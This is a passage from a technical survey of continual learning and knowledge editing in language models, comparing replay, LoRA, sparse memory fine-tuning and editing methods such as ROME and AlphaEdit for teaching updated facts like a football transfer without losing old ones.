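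An experiment with the language model Pythia-160M fits the theory. Elastic weight consolidation, tested at three strengths, left accuracy on old facts near 9%, about the same as without a penalty. The share of new answers that were completely correct fell from 69% to 40% at the weakest setting and to about 10% at the two stronger ones. Penalties worked much better in the earlier tests on GPT-2 Large and on Lithuanian text, but those tests measured text prediction and general skills. Separate facts may be harder to protect because the method assigns very little importance to facts the model holds with high confidence.

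### Replaying invented biographies

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on biographies of 20,000 others. Each person had a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a major and an employer. The main measure was first-token accuracy, the share of answers whose first token the model got right. Before the model trained on the new biographies, its accuracy on the original people was about 95%.

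The table compares training without replay to three ways of having the original model generate replay text. LAMOL, an older method, prompts the model with a special token. STOC, the paper's own method, has the model continue the snippets of new text that receive the most attention. The third method has it continue random snippets. The replay results are for a mixture with 80% new text.

| Replay text | First token, old people (%) | Whole answer, old people (%) | First token, new people (%) |
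|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 1.2 | 94.3 |
| Random snippets | 16.6 | 1.2 | 94.1 |
| LAMOL | 20.5 | 5.8 | 94.4 |
| STOC | 49.8 | 25.2 | 94.2 |

STOC preserved far more old knowledge than LAMOL without reducing the score on new people, though the model still lost almost half of its first-token accuracy. LAMOL's samples were so repetitive that few remained after the researchers removed duplicates. STOC also needed enough replay, and its score on old people dropped to 22.0% when 90% of the training text was new.

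The advantage was much smaller on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about 500 million parameters. Again with 80% new text, STOC scored 68% on old people and LAMOL 66%, compared with about 25% without replay. Replaying stored biographies worked better than either method. With one biography for each of the 100,000 original people, the model scored 94.9%, and 94.2% when old text made up only 10% of the mixture.

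Replaying biographies of many people worked better than repeating a few people. When the researchers kept the amount of replay the same but used two biographies for each of half the people, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.8%. If the model scored about 95% on the people whose biographies were replayed, it would have scored about 71% on the others. That is still far above 25%, so replaying one person's facts seems to help protect another's.

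Gains were smaller on real facts. On ZSRE, a set of factual questions, STOC raised Pythia's accuracy on old facts from 24.4% to 27.6% and lowered its accuracy on new ones from 48.5% to 47.2%. Some of the generated replay text for this set was nonsense about species that don't exist. The biographies were also an easier test than updating Messi's club, because none of the new people had an old answer to replace.

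### Why replay did badly with T5

The biography experiments and the T5 experiments of Jang and colleagues used replay in very different ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Mix-review had the worst ratio of forgetting to learning in the T5 experiments.

Mix-review adds random passages from the original training data. T5's original web text was about 750 times as large as the collection of news articles, so a random sample the size of the news collection would cover about 0.1% of the web text and probably miss most of the tested facts. The stored biographies, by contrast, covered every person in the test. Coverage may also explain why Mix-review did better in the GPT-2 updates. In those updates, the old text was a Wikipedia snapshot only about 13 times as large as a month's changes, and the test facts also came from Wikipedia.

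The timing also differed, because Mix-review lowers the share of old text towards zero as training proceeds. If the current mixture determines where training is heading, as in the one-layer model, the last part of training pulls the model towards the news alone. RecAdam's fading penalty has the same weakness.

Old text can also slow the learning of changed facts. With a fixed number of training steps, each old passage replaces a new one, and some old passages repeat outdated answers. Jang and colleagues warn that a model trained on old and new text together may not learn the recent answer, especially when there is much more old text. The biography test could not reveal this problem. No experiment has separated the effects of coverage, timing, dilution and outdated answers in the T5 results.

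### Filtering out outdated answers

Li and colleagues suggest filtering old text to keep its most useful knowledge, and adding dates to training documents, but they leave both for future work. A developer with a list of updated facts could use it to build a simple filter.

The safest source of replay material is text that is still current. A program that compares two Wikipedia snapshots to find changed passages can also collect the unchanged ones. For example, a passage about Messi's birthplace that remains in the later snapshot is better replay material than a sports report from 2019. Some outdated sentences will remain after this first step, because editors do not update every sentence at once.

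The developer can then search the remaining text for passages that name both the subject and the old answer, such as "Messi" and "Barcelona". The developer should remove passages that present the old answer as current, or add a date to them. For example, "Messi plays for Barcelona" could become "In 2019, Messi played for Barcelona", which keeps the fact about the past. The developer shouldn't delete every passage that mentions Messi, because that would also remove the sentences about Rosario. The search should also cover facts that depend on the updated one, such as his league, and phrases that refer to him without his name, such as "the Barcelona captain". A language model could check for these, and a person could review a sample of its decisions.

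Generated replay needs this filter even more, because it comes from a model whose knowledge predates the update. STOC is especially risky for updated facts, since it prompts that model with snippets of the new text. If a snippet ends in "Lionel Messi plays for", the old model will probably continue with "Barcelona".

### When web text needs replay

Whether an update needs replay also depends on how much old material the new text repeats. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They used 110 billion tokens from the first month and about 2.9 billion for each later update. One replay method took half of each month's training text from the current crawl and split the other half evenly among all earlier months. Another gave every month so far an equal share, so the newest crawl supplied less than 1% of the text by the last update.

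The table shows how well the models predicted material from before their latest update. As in the earlier *TiC-LM* results, the scores measure how far each model's perplexity is above a reference model's, so lower is better.

| Test material | No replay | Half old text | Equal share for each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.048 | 0.000 | −0.025 |
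| NumPy documentation | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Unchanged Wikipedia facts | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.106 |

On general web text, a training mixture with half old text removed most of the forgetting. It worsened the score on the current month from −0.011 to 0.007, while giving each month an equal share worsened it to 0.044. When the peak learning rate also fell from month to month, the half-old mixture roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years and used 62% less computing.

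Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a programming library first released in 1995. It made the models worse at predicting text from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and from the documentation of PyTorch, a library released in 2016. Web text from 2013 can't teach a model about PyTorch, and replaying it leaves less training for later text. Programming advice also becomes outdated quickly.

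For unchanged Wikipedia facts, replay hardly mattered once the learning rate fell from month to month. With that schedule, making half the training text old improved the score only from 0.010 to 0.007. Even without replay, scores on a month's facts were often best years after that month's crawl. Later web pages probably repeat many old facts, which provides some replay automatically. A training set about a few hundred transfers doesn't repeat old facts in this way, so it probably needs deliberate replay more than a month of web text does.

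### Replay text from the model itself

Developers often don't have the text that a model was originally trained on. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a substitute, which is text sampled from the model itself. The researchers froze a copy of the model before the update, gave it only the marker that opens a document, and sampled one token at a time. This worked even with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model tuned for conversation. Its samples included the start of a medical paper, an article about Cinderella and some Python code.

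They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. They tried two ways of using the replay text: training the model to predict the next word, and using a KL penalty to train it to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next word.

| Replay text | Predicting the next word | Matching the original probabilities |
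|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model | More forgetting than with matching | Almost no forgetting |
| Taken from another model's training data | More forgetting than with no replay | Almost no forgetting |

Next-word training on another model's data was probably harmful because it trained the model to imitate that data in addition to learning Verilog. Matching probabilities only trains the model to keep predicting as it did before. On text the model generated, both methods have the same gradient on average, but matching is less noisy because it uses the probability of every candidate word instead of one sampled word.

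Like any KL penalty, matching the original model's predictions on passages about changed facts works against the update. Editing such a passage to name Paris Saint-Germain doesn't help, because the original model still predicts "Barcelona" after "Messi plays for". The developer should leave these passages out of this kind of replay.

The strength of replay depends on how heavily the old text is weighted in the loss, as well as on its share of the training text. By default, the researchers used one replay passage for every four new ones, or 20% old text. In some tests, they also multiplied the replay loss by 10, so the old text influenced the update far more than it would have through its share alone. A developer who copies the share but not the multiplier would get much weaker protection against forgetting.

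Replay can't make up for a lack of capacity. Even with replay, the saturated model with 6 million parameters described earlier, which had been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not learn Spanish without losing English, while a model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could. When a model had enough capacity, replay also allowed a higher learning rate without the forgetting it usually causes. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, so the capacity limit may matter less for a small update to a large model.

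### Choosing old text during training

A fixed mixture may spend much of its replay on passages that the model still predicts well. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, instead let old and new passages compete for each batch. They give every candidate a score:

new passage's score = current loss − loss of a copy trained only on the new text

old passage's score = current loss − loss of the original model

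The score for a new passage estimates how much the model still has to learn from it, while the score for an old passage measures how much worse the model has become at predicting it. If a new passage has a current loss of 2.0 and the specialised copy reaches 1.5, its score is 0.5. An old passage whose loss has risen from 1.4 to 1.7 scores 0.3, so it ranks lower. The program scores twice as many passages as it needs and trains the model on the top half.

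Replay starts at zero, because the current model is still identical to the original, and grows as the model forgets. This is the reverse of Mix-review's schedule. In the researchers' runs, old text made up 19–32% of the batches by the end of training. In a German-language update, the kinds of text the model was most prone to forget appeared at up to 2.1 times their normal rate.

The table shows results for a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained on legal text. Every run used about 12.4 billion tokens, so runs with more old text had less new text. The last column is the average fall in accuracy across four groups of abilities.

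| Share of old text | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Chosen on demand, 21% on average | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |

Making old text 10% of the training mix removed 77% of the rise in general loss and did not harm learning. Raising the share from 20% to 50% reduced forgetting further but made the model worse at predicting legal text. Thede and colleagues emphasise that their method cut the rise in general loss by 43% compared with a 10% share of old text. The reduction was only 13% compared with a fixed 20% share, which is close to what their method used.

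The benefit was less consistent for Qwen models. Their original training text isn't public, so the researchers used the Nvidia model's data instead. In a German update to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell by 6.1 points with replay on demand and by 5.2 with a fixed share of 17%, although replay on demand did slightly better on both measures of loss. Each setting had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance. Replay on demand also requires a separate training run to make a specialised copy of the model, though a smaller copy worked about as well in one test. Its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to try several fixed shares.

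In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) schedule individual passages with SuperMemo-2, an algorithm designed for human learners. Whenever the model trains on a passage, the program converts the passage's perplexity into a score from 0 (perplexity of 5,000 or more) to 5 (below 50). If the score is below 3, the passage is due again at the next step. Otherwise, the gap before its next review grows. A passage that always scores 4 returns after gaps of 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 steps. The schedule covers both new and old passages.

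They tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using matched old and new versions of 31,729 Wikipedia articles. Every replay method used a target of 20% old text. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Method | Old knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3 | 13.1 |
| No replay | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Random replay | 25.2 | 13.6 |
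| Passages with the highest perplexity | 27.4 | 38.8 |
| Spaced repetition | 49.0 | about 20 |

Spaced repetition kept most of the old knowledge, while always choosing the hardest passages taught the most new knowledge. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, but several results are far below that. This suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer, so the scores may partly reflect how well each method preserved the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

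On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scores on old knowledge differed less: 43.0% without replay, 46.2% with random replay and 51.6% with spaced repetition. The model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 77.6% to 38.8% without replay, 6.8% with random replay and 76.7% with spaced repetition. It would be surprising if random replay did that much harm, and each method was run only once.

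Atreya and colleagues also varied the share of old text for TinyLlama with spaced repetition. Accuracy on old knowledge was 23.6% with 5% old text, 49.6% with 20%, 23.4% with 35% and 27.4% with 95%. These results are weak evidence that 20% is the best share, because more practice on old text should not halve the score on old knowledge.

Both selection methods have a serious weakness when facts change. After a successful update, the model assigns a lower probability to "Messi plays for Barcelona" than before. Replay on demand counts this as forgetting and moves the sentence up the ranking. Spaced repetition may lower the sentence's recall score and bring it back sooner. As the model learns the transfer better, both methods may therefore replay the old sentence more, which could reverse the update. Neither experiment tested this directly, but a developer should remove outdated passages before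 using either method.

### A replay share for 500 transfers

Suppose a developer has 500 transfers to teach and has written 24 examples of about 20 tokens for each. That makes 12,000 examples, or 240,000 tokens. The amount of replay for a given share is

old tokens = new tokens × old share / (1 − old share)

| Old share | Old tokens | Total tokens | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27,000 | 267,000 | 11% |
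| 20% | 60,000 | 300,000 | 25% |
| 50% | 240,000 | 480,000 | 100% |

Because the update is so small, the developer can add replay without removing any new examples and train for longer. A 20% share of replay is a reasonable starting point. Most of the benefit in the legal update came from the first 10–20%, and generated replay became much less effective below 20% in the Pythia test. Both experiments differ greatly from an update on a list of transfers, so the developer should also test other shares.

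Half of the 60,000 old tokens could go to 1,500 short sentences about unchanged facts, with two for each transferred player and one for each of 500 players who stayed at their clubs. Each fact should appear only once per pass, since covering more people worked better than repetition in the biography test. The other half could be 150 general passages of about 200 tokens, including instructions and mathematics, to protect broader abilities. The developer should test stability on different unchanged facts, because a good score on replayed sentences may only mean the model has memorised them.

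The developer then trains one model for each share, with the same number of passes over the new examples. The following results, invented to illustrate the choice, cover all 500 transfers and 1,000 unchanged facts that the model knew before the update.

| Old share | Unchanged facts right | New clubs right | Old clubs given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 840 | 410 | 40 |
| 10% | 930 | 408 | 42 |
| 20% | 955 | 405 | 44 |
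| 50% | 962 | 380 | 70 |

With equal weights, the average scores are 83.0%, 87.3%, 88.3% and 86.1%, so 20% is the best choice. It remains the best as long as unchanged facts get between about 19% and 88% of the weight. If the share were raised to 50%, the model would preserve 7 more unchanged facts, but it would get 25 fewer new clubs right and give 26 more outdated answers. The increase in outdated answers suggests the filter missed some passages about the players' old clubs. The developer should search the replay text for these passages and repeat the 50% run before ruling out that share.

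## Writing new facts into a small part of the network

Replay repairs damage to old facts as it occurs. A developer can also try to prevent the damage by changing only a small part of the network. The new facts can go into added layers, a low-rank addition to the existing weights, a few selected weights, or a single layer that the developer edits with a formula. A question about an old fact, such as Messi's birthplace, still passes through the changed part, so the answer can change even if the weights that originally produced it stay the same.

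### Adding new modules

K-Adapter and Modular preserved the most invariant facts in the T5 experiments. K-Adapter adds new layers to T5. Modular adds a second, much smaller encoder (the part that processes the input) and keeps the single decoder (the part that generates the answer).

Both methods add parameters at every update. The table shows Jang and colleagues' results from updating T5 twice, each time with half a year of news. Before the updates, T5 got 24.17% of the invariant facts right.

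| Method | Parameters after one update (millions) | Parameters after two (millions) | Invariant facts after two updates (%) | First-half news after one update (%) | First-half news after two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 737 | 737 | 9.40 | 20.60 | 14.37 |
| LoRA | 738 | 740 | 13.25 | 20.79 | 16.07 |
| K-Adapter, two added layers | 762 | 788 | 15.78 | 20.60 | 16.07 |
| Modular | 773 | 809 | 14.66 | 18.90 | 15.31 |

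K-Adapter matched plain training on news from the second half, scoring 23.38%, and kept many more invariant facts. But it lost over a third of its gain on facts from the first half's news, where T5 had started at 8.69%. Modular adds 36 million parameters per update, so monthly updates for ten years would add about 4.3 billion, almost six times the size of the original model.

These experiments are a weak test of freezing because training still updated more than half the weights in each model: 427 million of K-Adapter's 762 million parameters, 438 million of Modular's 773 million and 403 million of LoRA's 738 million. Judging by these counts, training seems to have updated the decoder in all three. LoRA's results on T5 are therefore a poor guide to LoRA in its usual form, which trains less than 1% of the weights.

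### Low-rank additions

LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* frozen and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product has the same shape as *W*:

new matrix = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × *A* × *B*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The developer chooses the rank *r*, which is usually small, and the scale *α*. Most programs start with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the addition to *W* is zero before training.

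A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At a rank of 16, *A* and *B* together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. If the estimate of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for whole models also applies to LoRA, and each updated fact takes 20 bits, *A* and *B* could hold 13,000 to 26,000 facts.

Although LoRA trains few numbers, it changes almost every weight in the matrix. If *A* is the column (1, 2) and *B* is the row (3, 4), their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). All four entries are nonzero, but the second row must be a multiple of the first. A low rank restricts the pattern of the changes but doesn't confine them to one part of the matrix, so they can still interfere with the fact about Rosario.

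*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The table shows scores after 16 to 20 billion tokens of continual pretraining, with a LoRA rank of 256. The scores for old abilities are averages over three tests of common sense and school science.

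| Training text | New task, LoRA (%) | New task, full (%) | Old abilities, LoRA (%) | Old abilities, full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Mathematics | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |

On programming, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, and it needed 20 billion tokens to reach a score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. On mathematics, full fine-tuning learned far more and forgot hardly any more, so LoRA offered little benefit. LoRA generally learned more and forgot more at higher ranks. After four passes through a set of programming instructions, it scored 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, which matched the best full fine-tuning run. Biderman and colleagues also found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning have a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks, which may explain why low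 ranks fell short.

Later results make LoRA's advantage look less dependable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but that it forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates. In 2026, *Forgetting in Language Models* reported that LoRA "learns less and forgets more". That experiment used a model with 205 million parameters, 10 million tokens of mathematical text and one low learning rate for every method. A rate that suits full fine-tuning can be too low for LoRA, which could explain the weaker learning. It could explain the extra forgetting only if LoRA trained for many more steps before it stopped improving. One result from a small model doesn't overturn the earlier results, but a developer can't assume that a LoRA update is safe because it trains few parameters.

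*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes LaLoRA, which reduces forgetting by applying a penalty like that of elastic weight consolidation to the LoRA weights. It preserved about 4 percentage points more of the old performance than plain LoRA. Estimating the weights' importance from a broader range of old material reduced forgetting further.

When a model is updated repeatedly, each new addition can also interfere with earlier ones. *JumpLoRA* (Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues, 2026) sets the smallest entries of the product *A* × *B* to zero so that different updates change different weights, whereas O-LoRA keeps the additions at right angles. At first, the cut-off keeps as many entries as *A* and *B* have parameters, which leaves more than 99% of the weights unchanged for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16. Training then adjusts the cut-off. The method improved on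 two existing ways of training LoRA on a series of tasks, but the tasks were text classification, so it may not work as well for facts.

### Training only selected weights

The simplest way to select weights is to freeze every layer but one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-2 XL, training one layer on one false statement from CounterFact at a time. The model then ranked the new answer above the original in every case. But on questions about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, it ranked the right answer higher only 40.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before training. Capping the size of each weight change raised this to 70.3%, but the new answer then carried over to only 48.7% of paraphrases, compared with 87.9% without the cap.

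A whole layer is evidently too much to update, because every fact passes through it. Clemente and colleagues trained only little-used neurons, but the model then learned too little. Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Lin and colleagues compared with LoRA and full fine-tuning, chooses which weights to update for each batch based on which ones the model uses to process the text.

This method needs a model with a memory layer. Lin and colleagues replaced part of layer 12 in a 22-layer model with a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the model makes four lookups, each of which compares a query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches and blends their values. In principle, an update could therefore store Messi's new club by changing only a few of the million values.

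Training every slot that a batch uses still causes severe forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or broad topics. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots by how specific they are to the new text. They borrow a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (uses of the slot in this batch / all slot uses in this batch) × log( / (background batches that use the slot + 1))

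The background consists of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text. Suppose a batch of new facts uses slots 10,000 times. It uses one slot 200 times, but that slot also appears in 900 background batches, so its score is 0.02 × log(1,001/901) = 0.002. It uses another slot only 50 times, but that slot appears in just 9 background batches, so its score is 0.005 × log(1,001/10) = 0.023. The second slot ranks higher even though the batch uses it less. The program trains the values of the top-ranked slots and freezes everything else.

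With 500 slots trained per batch, the sparse method lowered the NaturalQuestions score by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. In a second test, Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, one at a time, with up to 10,000 slots per batch. The model learned to answer the related questions equally well with all three methods, and it again forgot much less with the sparse method. When slots were ranked only by how often the batch used them, the model learned about as much but forgot more, and the difference grew when fewer slots could change.

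Forgetting also depends on the choice of background text. The model forgot more when Lin and colleagues used the new quiz facts themselves as the background, because the ranking no longer filtered out slots that the model also used for other material. A developer updating a model with football transfers should therefore include players who did not move in the background text.

Individual facts seem to occupy few slots. The question about a fact and all the paraphrases used to teach it typically shared 100 to 500 slots. In two of three published examples, training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

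The main drawback is that ordinary language models have no memory layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to a finished Qwen model with 500 million parameters by replacing parts of three layers and discarding the old weights. This damaged the model, so they had to train the new layers on general conversations before teaching it new facts. The repaired model then learned quiz facts within a few hundred steps and forgot less than with full fine-tuning. They also tried ranking memory slots by how surprising their use was compared with background use, which helped on one set of questions but caused slightly more forgetting on another.

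Both projects taught models quiz facts rather than facts that had changed. If a model often uses the slots that produce an outdated answer, such as "Barcelona", when it processes the background text, the ranking will tend to leave those slots frozen and so preserve the outdated answer along with the rest of the old knowledge.

### Editing one fact by formula

Direct editing calculates the new weights from a formula instead of finding them by repeated training steps on the whole network. To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The most effective states were those just before the answer and those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's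 name. In the second group, most of the effect came from the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes one token at a time.

Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix in that part, *W*, as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and multiplying it by *W* gives a value that carries information about the subject:

*W* × key = value

To change a fact, their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), needs a key and a new value. It takes the key from the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random openings. It then searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty discourages values that would change how the model continues "Lionel Messi is a". With both in hand, ROME makes this change:

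new *W* = *W* + (new value − *W* × key) × *u*ᵀ / (*u* · key), where *u* = *C*⁻¹ × key

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. Multiplying the new *W* by Messi's key cancels the denominator and gives exactly the new value. The change has rank one because it is one column times one row.

The matrix *C* records which directions are common among keys from Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the change away from them. Without *C*, the formula is the same step that ruined fact A in the model with two weights. For any other key, the damage is

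change in value = (new value − old value) × (*u* · other key) / (*u* · Messi's key)

If that last ratio is 0.05 for Sergio Busquets, 5% of Messi's correction leaks into the value for Busquets.

The formula offers much less protection for other facts about Messi. A language model processes text from left to right, so its computation at the last token of "Messi" is the same whether "plays for" or "was born in" follows. Both prompts therefore have the same key and the same value. The new value has to produce Paris Saint-Germain as his club and still produce Rosario as his birthplace, but only the KL penalty encourages it to preserve the birthplace. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "Messi plays for" does not add him to the model's answer about the Paris squad, which needs a separate edit.

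### Scoring an edit

Researchers usually score edits on three kinds of prompt. The success score is how often the model, when given the edited prompt, assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to other wordings of the prompt. Locality, also called specificity or the neighbourhood score, is how often the model still assigns the old answer the higher probability on prompts about similar subjects for which that answer is still right. The first two scores measure plasticity, and locality measures stability.

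The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL after single edits from CounterFact. The last column is the harmonic mean of the three scores.

| Method | Success (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Locality (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Training one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Training one layer, capped changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

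ROME was the only one of these methods that did well on all three scores. However, a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly. Each score compares only two answers, so an edit succeeds if the model gives Paris Saint-Germain a 2% probability and Barcelona 1%, even when it would answer "Real Madrid". Locality also covers only other subjects, so an edit could erase Messi's birthplace without lowering any of the three scores. A developer should add questions about the subject's unchanged facts and check what the model answers.

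### Protecting other subjects with a null space

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, its successor, calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers. It minimises the error on the new facts plus the error on a sample of old ones, so reducing one error can still increase the other.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove this trade-off for the protected sample. Put the protected keys side by side as the columns of a matrix *K*₀, and their values as the columns of *V*₀, so that *WK*₀ = *V*₀. After a change *Δ* to the weights, the layer's outputs for those keys are

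(*W* + *Δ*)*K*₀ = *V*₀ + *ΔK*₀

The outputs stay the same if *ΔK*₀ = 0, which means that every row of *Δ* is orthogonal to every protected key. Vectors with this property make up the null space of *K*₀.

Fang and colleagues take the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, which makes *K*₀ very wide, so they work with the smaller square matrix *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, which has the same null space. If a row *x* gives *xK*₀*K*₀ᵀ = 0, then *xK*₀*K*₀ᵀ*x*ᵀ, the squared length of *xK*₀, is also zero, and therefore *xK*₀ = 0.

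They then split the square matrix into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the protected keys use it. They keep the directions whose eigenvalues are close to zero as the columns of a matrix *U*, and calculate *P* = *UU*ᵀ. Multiplying a change by *P* removes any part that would affect the protected keys:

(*W* + *ΔP*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀ = *V*₀

The remaining task is to fit the new facts, with keys *K*₁ and values *V*₁, using only the allowed changes. AlphaEdit minimises

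‖(*W* + *ΔP*)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖² + ‖*ΔP*‖² + ‖*ΔPK*ₚ‖²

The double bars with a square stand for the sum of all squared entries. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys are *K*ₚ. The minimum has an exact formula, with *R* = *V*₁ − *WK*₁ as the correction needed:

*ΔP* = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

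Here *I* is the identity matrix, which comes from the penalty on size. In the model with two weights, protecting fact A leaves only the second weight free. Without the size penalty, a projected edit of fact B directly reaches (1, −2), the solution that training on B alone did not reach. Protecting fact C as well would leave no free direction, so no edit would be possible.

A real layer can run short of free directions in the same way. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any below 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys. If Messi's birthplace and his club share a key, the method cannot protect his birthplace while changing his club, because a projection that fixed the value for that key would also block the edit.

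### Why long series of edits break models

A side effect on unrelated outputs that is harmless after one edit can become serious after thousands. Suppose each edit shifts some unrelated output by 0.01. After 2,000 edits, the shifts add up to about 0.45 if their directions are random, but 20 if they all point the same way. Fang and colleagues found that the internal representations of an edited Llama 3 model drifted away from those of the original, which they attribute to editing methods that give too much weight to fitting the new facts. As the drift builds up, the model forgets more and eventually stops writing coherent text.

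The table shows their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. PRUNE and RECT are earlier remedies that limit the edits. PRUNE shrinks the largest components of the accumulated change, and RECT keeps only the weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights.

| Method | Success (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
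| No edits | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| PRUNE | 68.3 | 64.8 | 49.8 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Each score compares two answers, so choosing at random would give about 50% in every column. ROME and MEMIT were not far above that, so the edited models had lost much of both the old and the new knowledge. The damage varied by model, however, and MEMIT still had a success score of 98.6% on GPT-J. With AlphaEdit, the model learned nearly all the edits, but its locality was almost 22 points below the unedited model's. The proof covers only the 100,000 protected triples, which may not include the neighbouring subjects in the test.

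Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got all three scores within about a point of the originals. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance stayed stable up to 3,000 but worsened after about 5,000. AlphaEdit calculates the projection only once, from the unedited model, so the projection may no longer describe the model after thousands of edits. The term that protects earlier edits also covers more keys as edits accumulate, which leaves less room for new ones.

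The method worked unevenly on newer models, partly because its code was written for a particular arrangement of layers and tokens. On a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, success was 91.7%, but locality fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. Long series of edits also reduced models' general abilities and made them worse at refusing unsafe requests, neither of which the three editing scores measure.

### Half a million real edits

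Most editing tests use a few thousand invented changes. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger test, WikiBigEdit, built from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 questions with answers, in eight batches. Some of the changes reflect real events, while others add old facts that Wikidata was missing, such as the name of the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor. WikiBigEdit therefore tests learning many facts more than replacing outdated ones.

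They compared three approaches on five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first was editing with MEMIT, ROME, a variant of ROME, and WISE, which stores edited copies of some weights and picks one for each question. The second was fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 4. The third was retrieval, which left the models unchanged, stored the questions and answers outside them, and added the two closest matches to each prompt.

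ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy on the edited facts fell steadily to the level of an unedited model within 10,000 edits. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit, but that method declined after about 5,000 edits in the later reproduction, so it probably would not have handled 500,000.

LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 facts. After that, the model's accuracy fell back to its level before the updates, and below it on some tests. When Thede and colleagues averaged the old and new LoRA weights after each batch, the model learned more slowly at first but kept improving, and training on later batches sometimes raised its scores on earlier ones. Higher LoRA ranks would have provided more capacity, but they were unstable and failed completely on one of the models.

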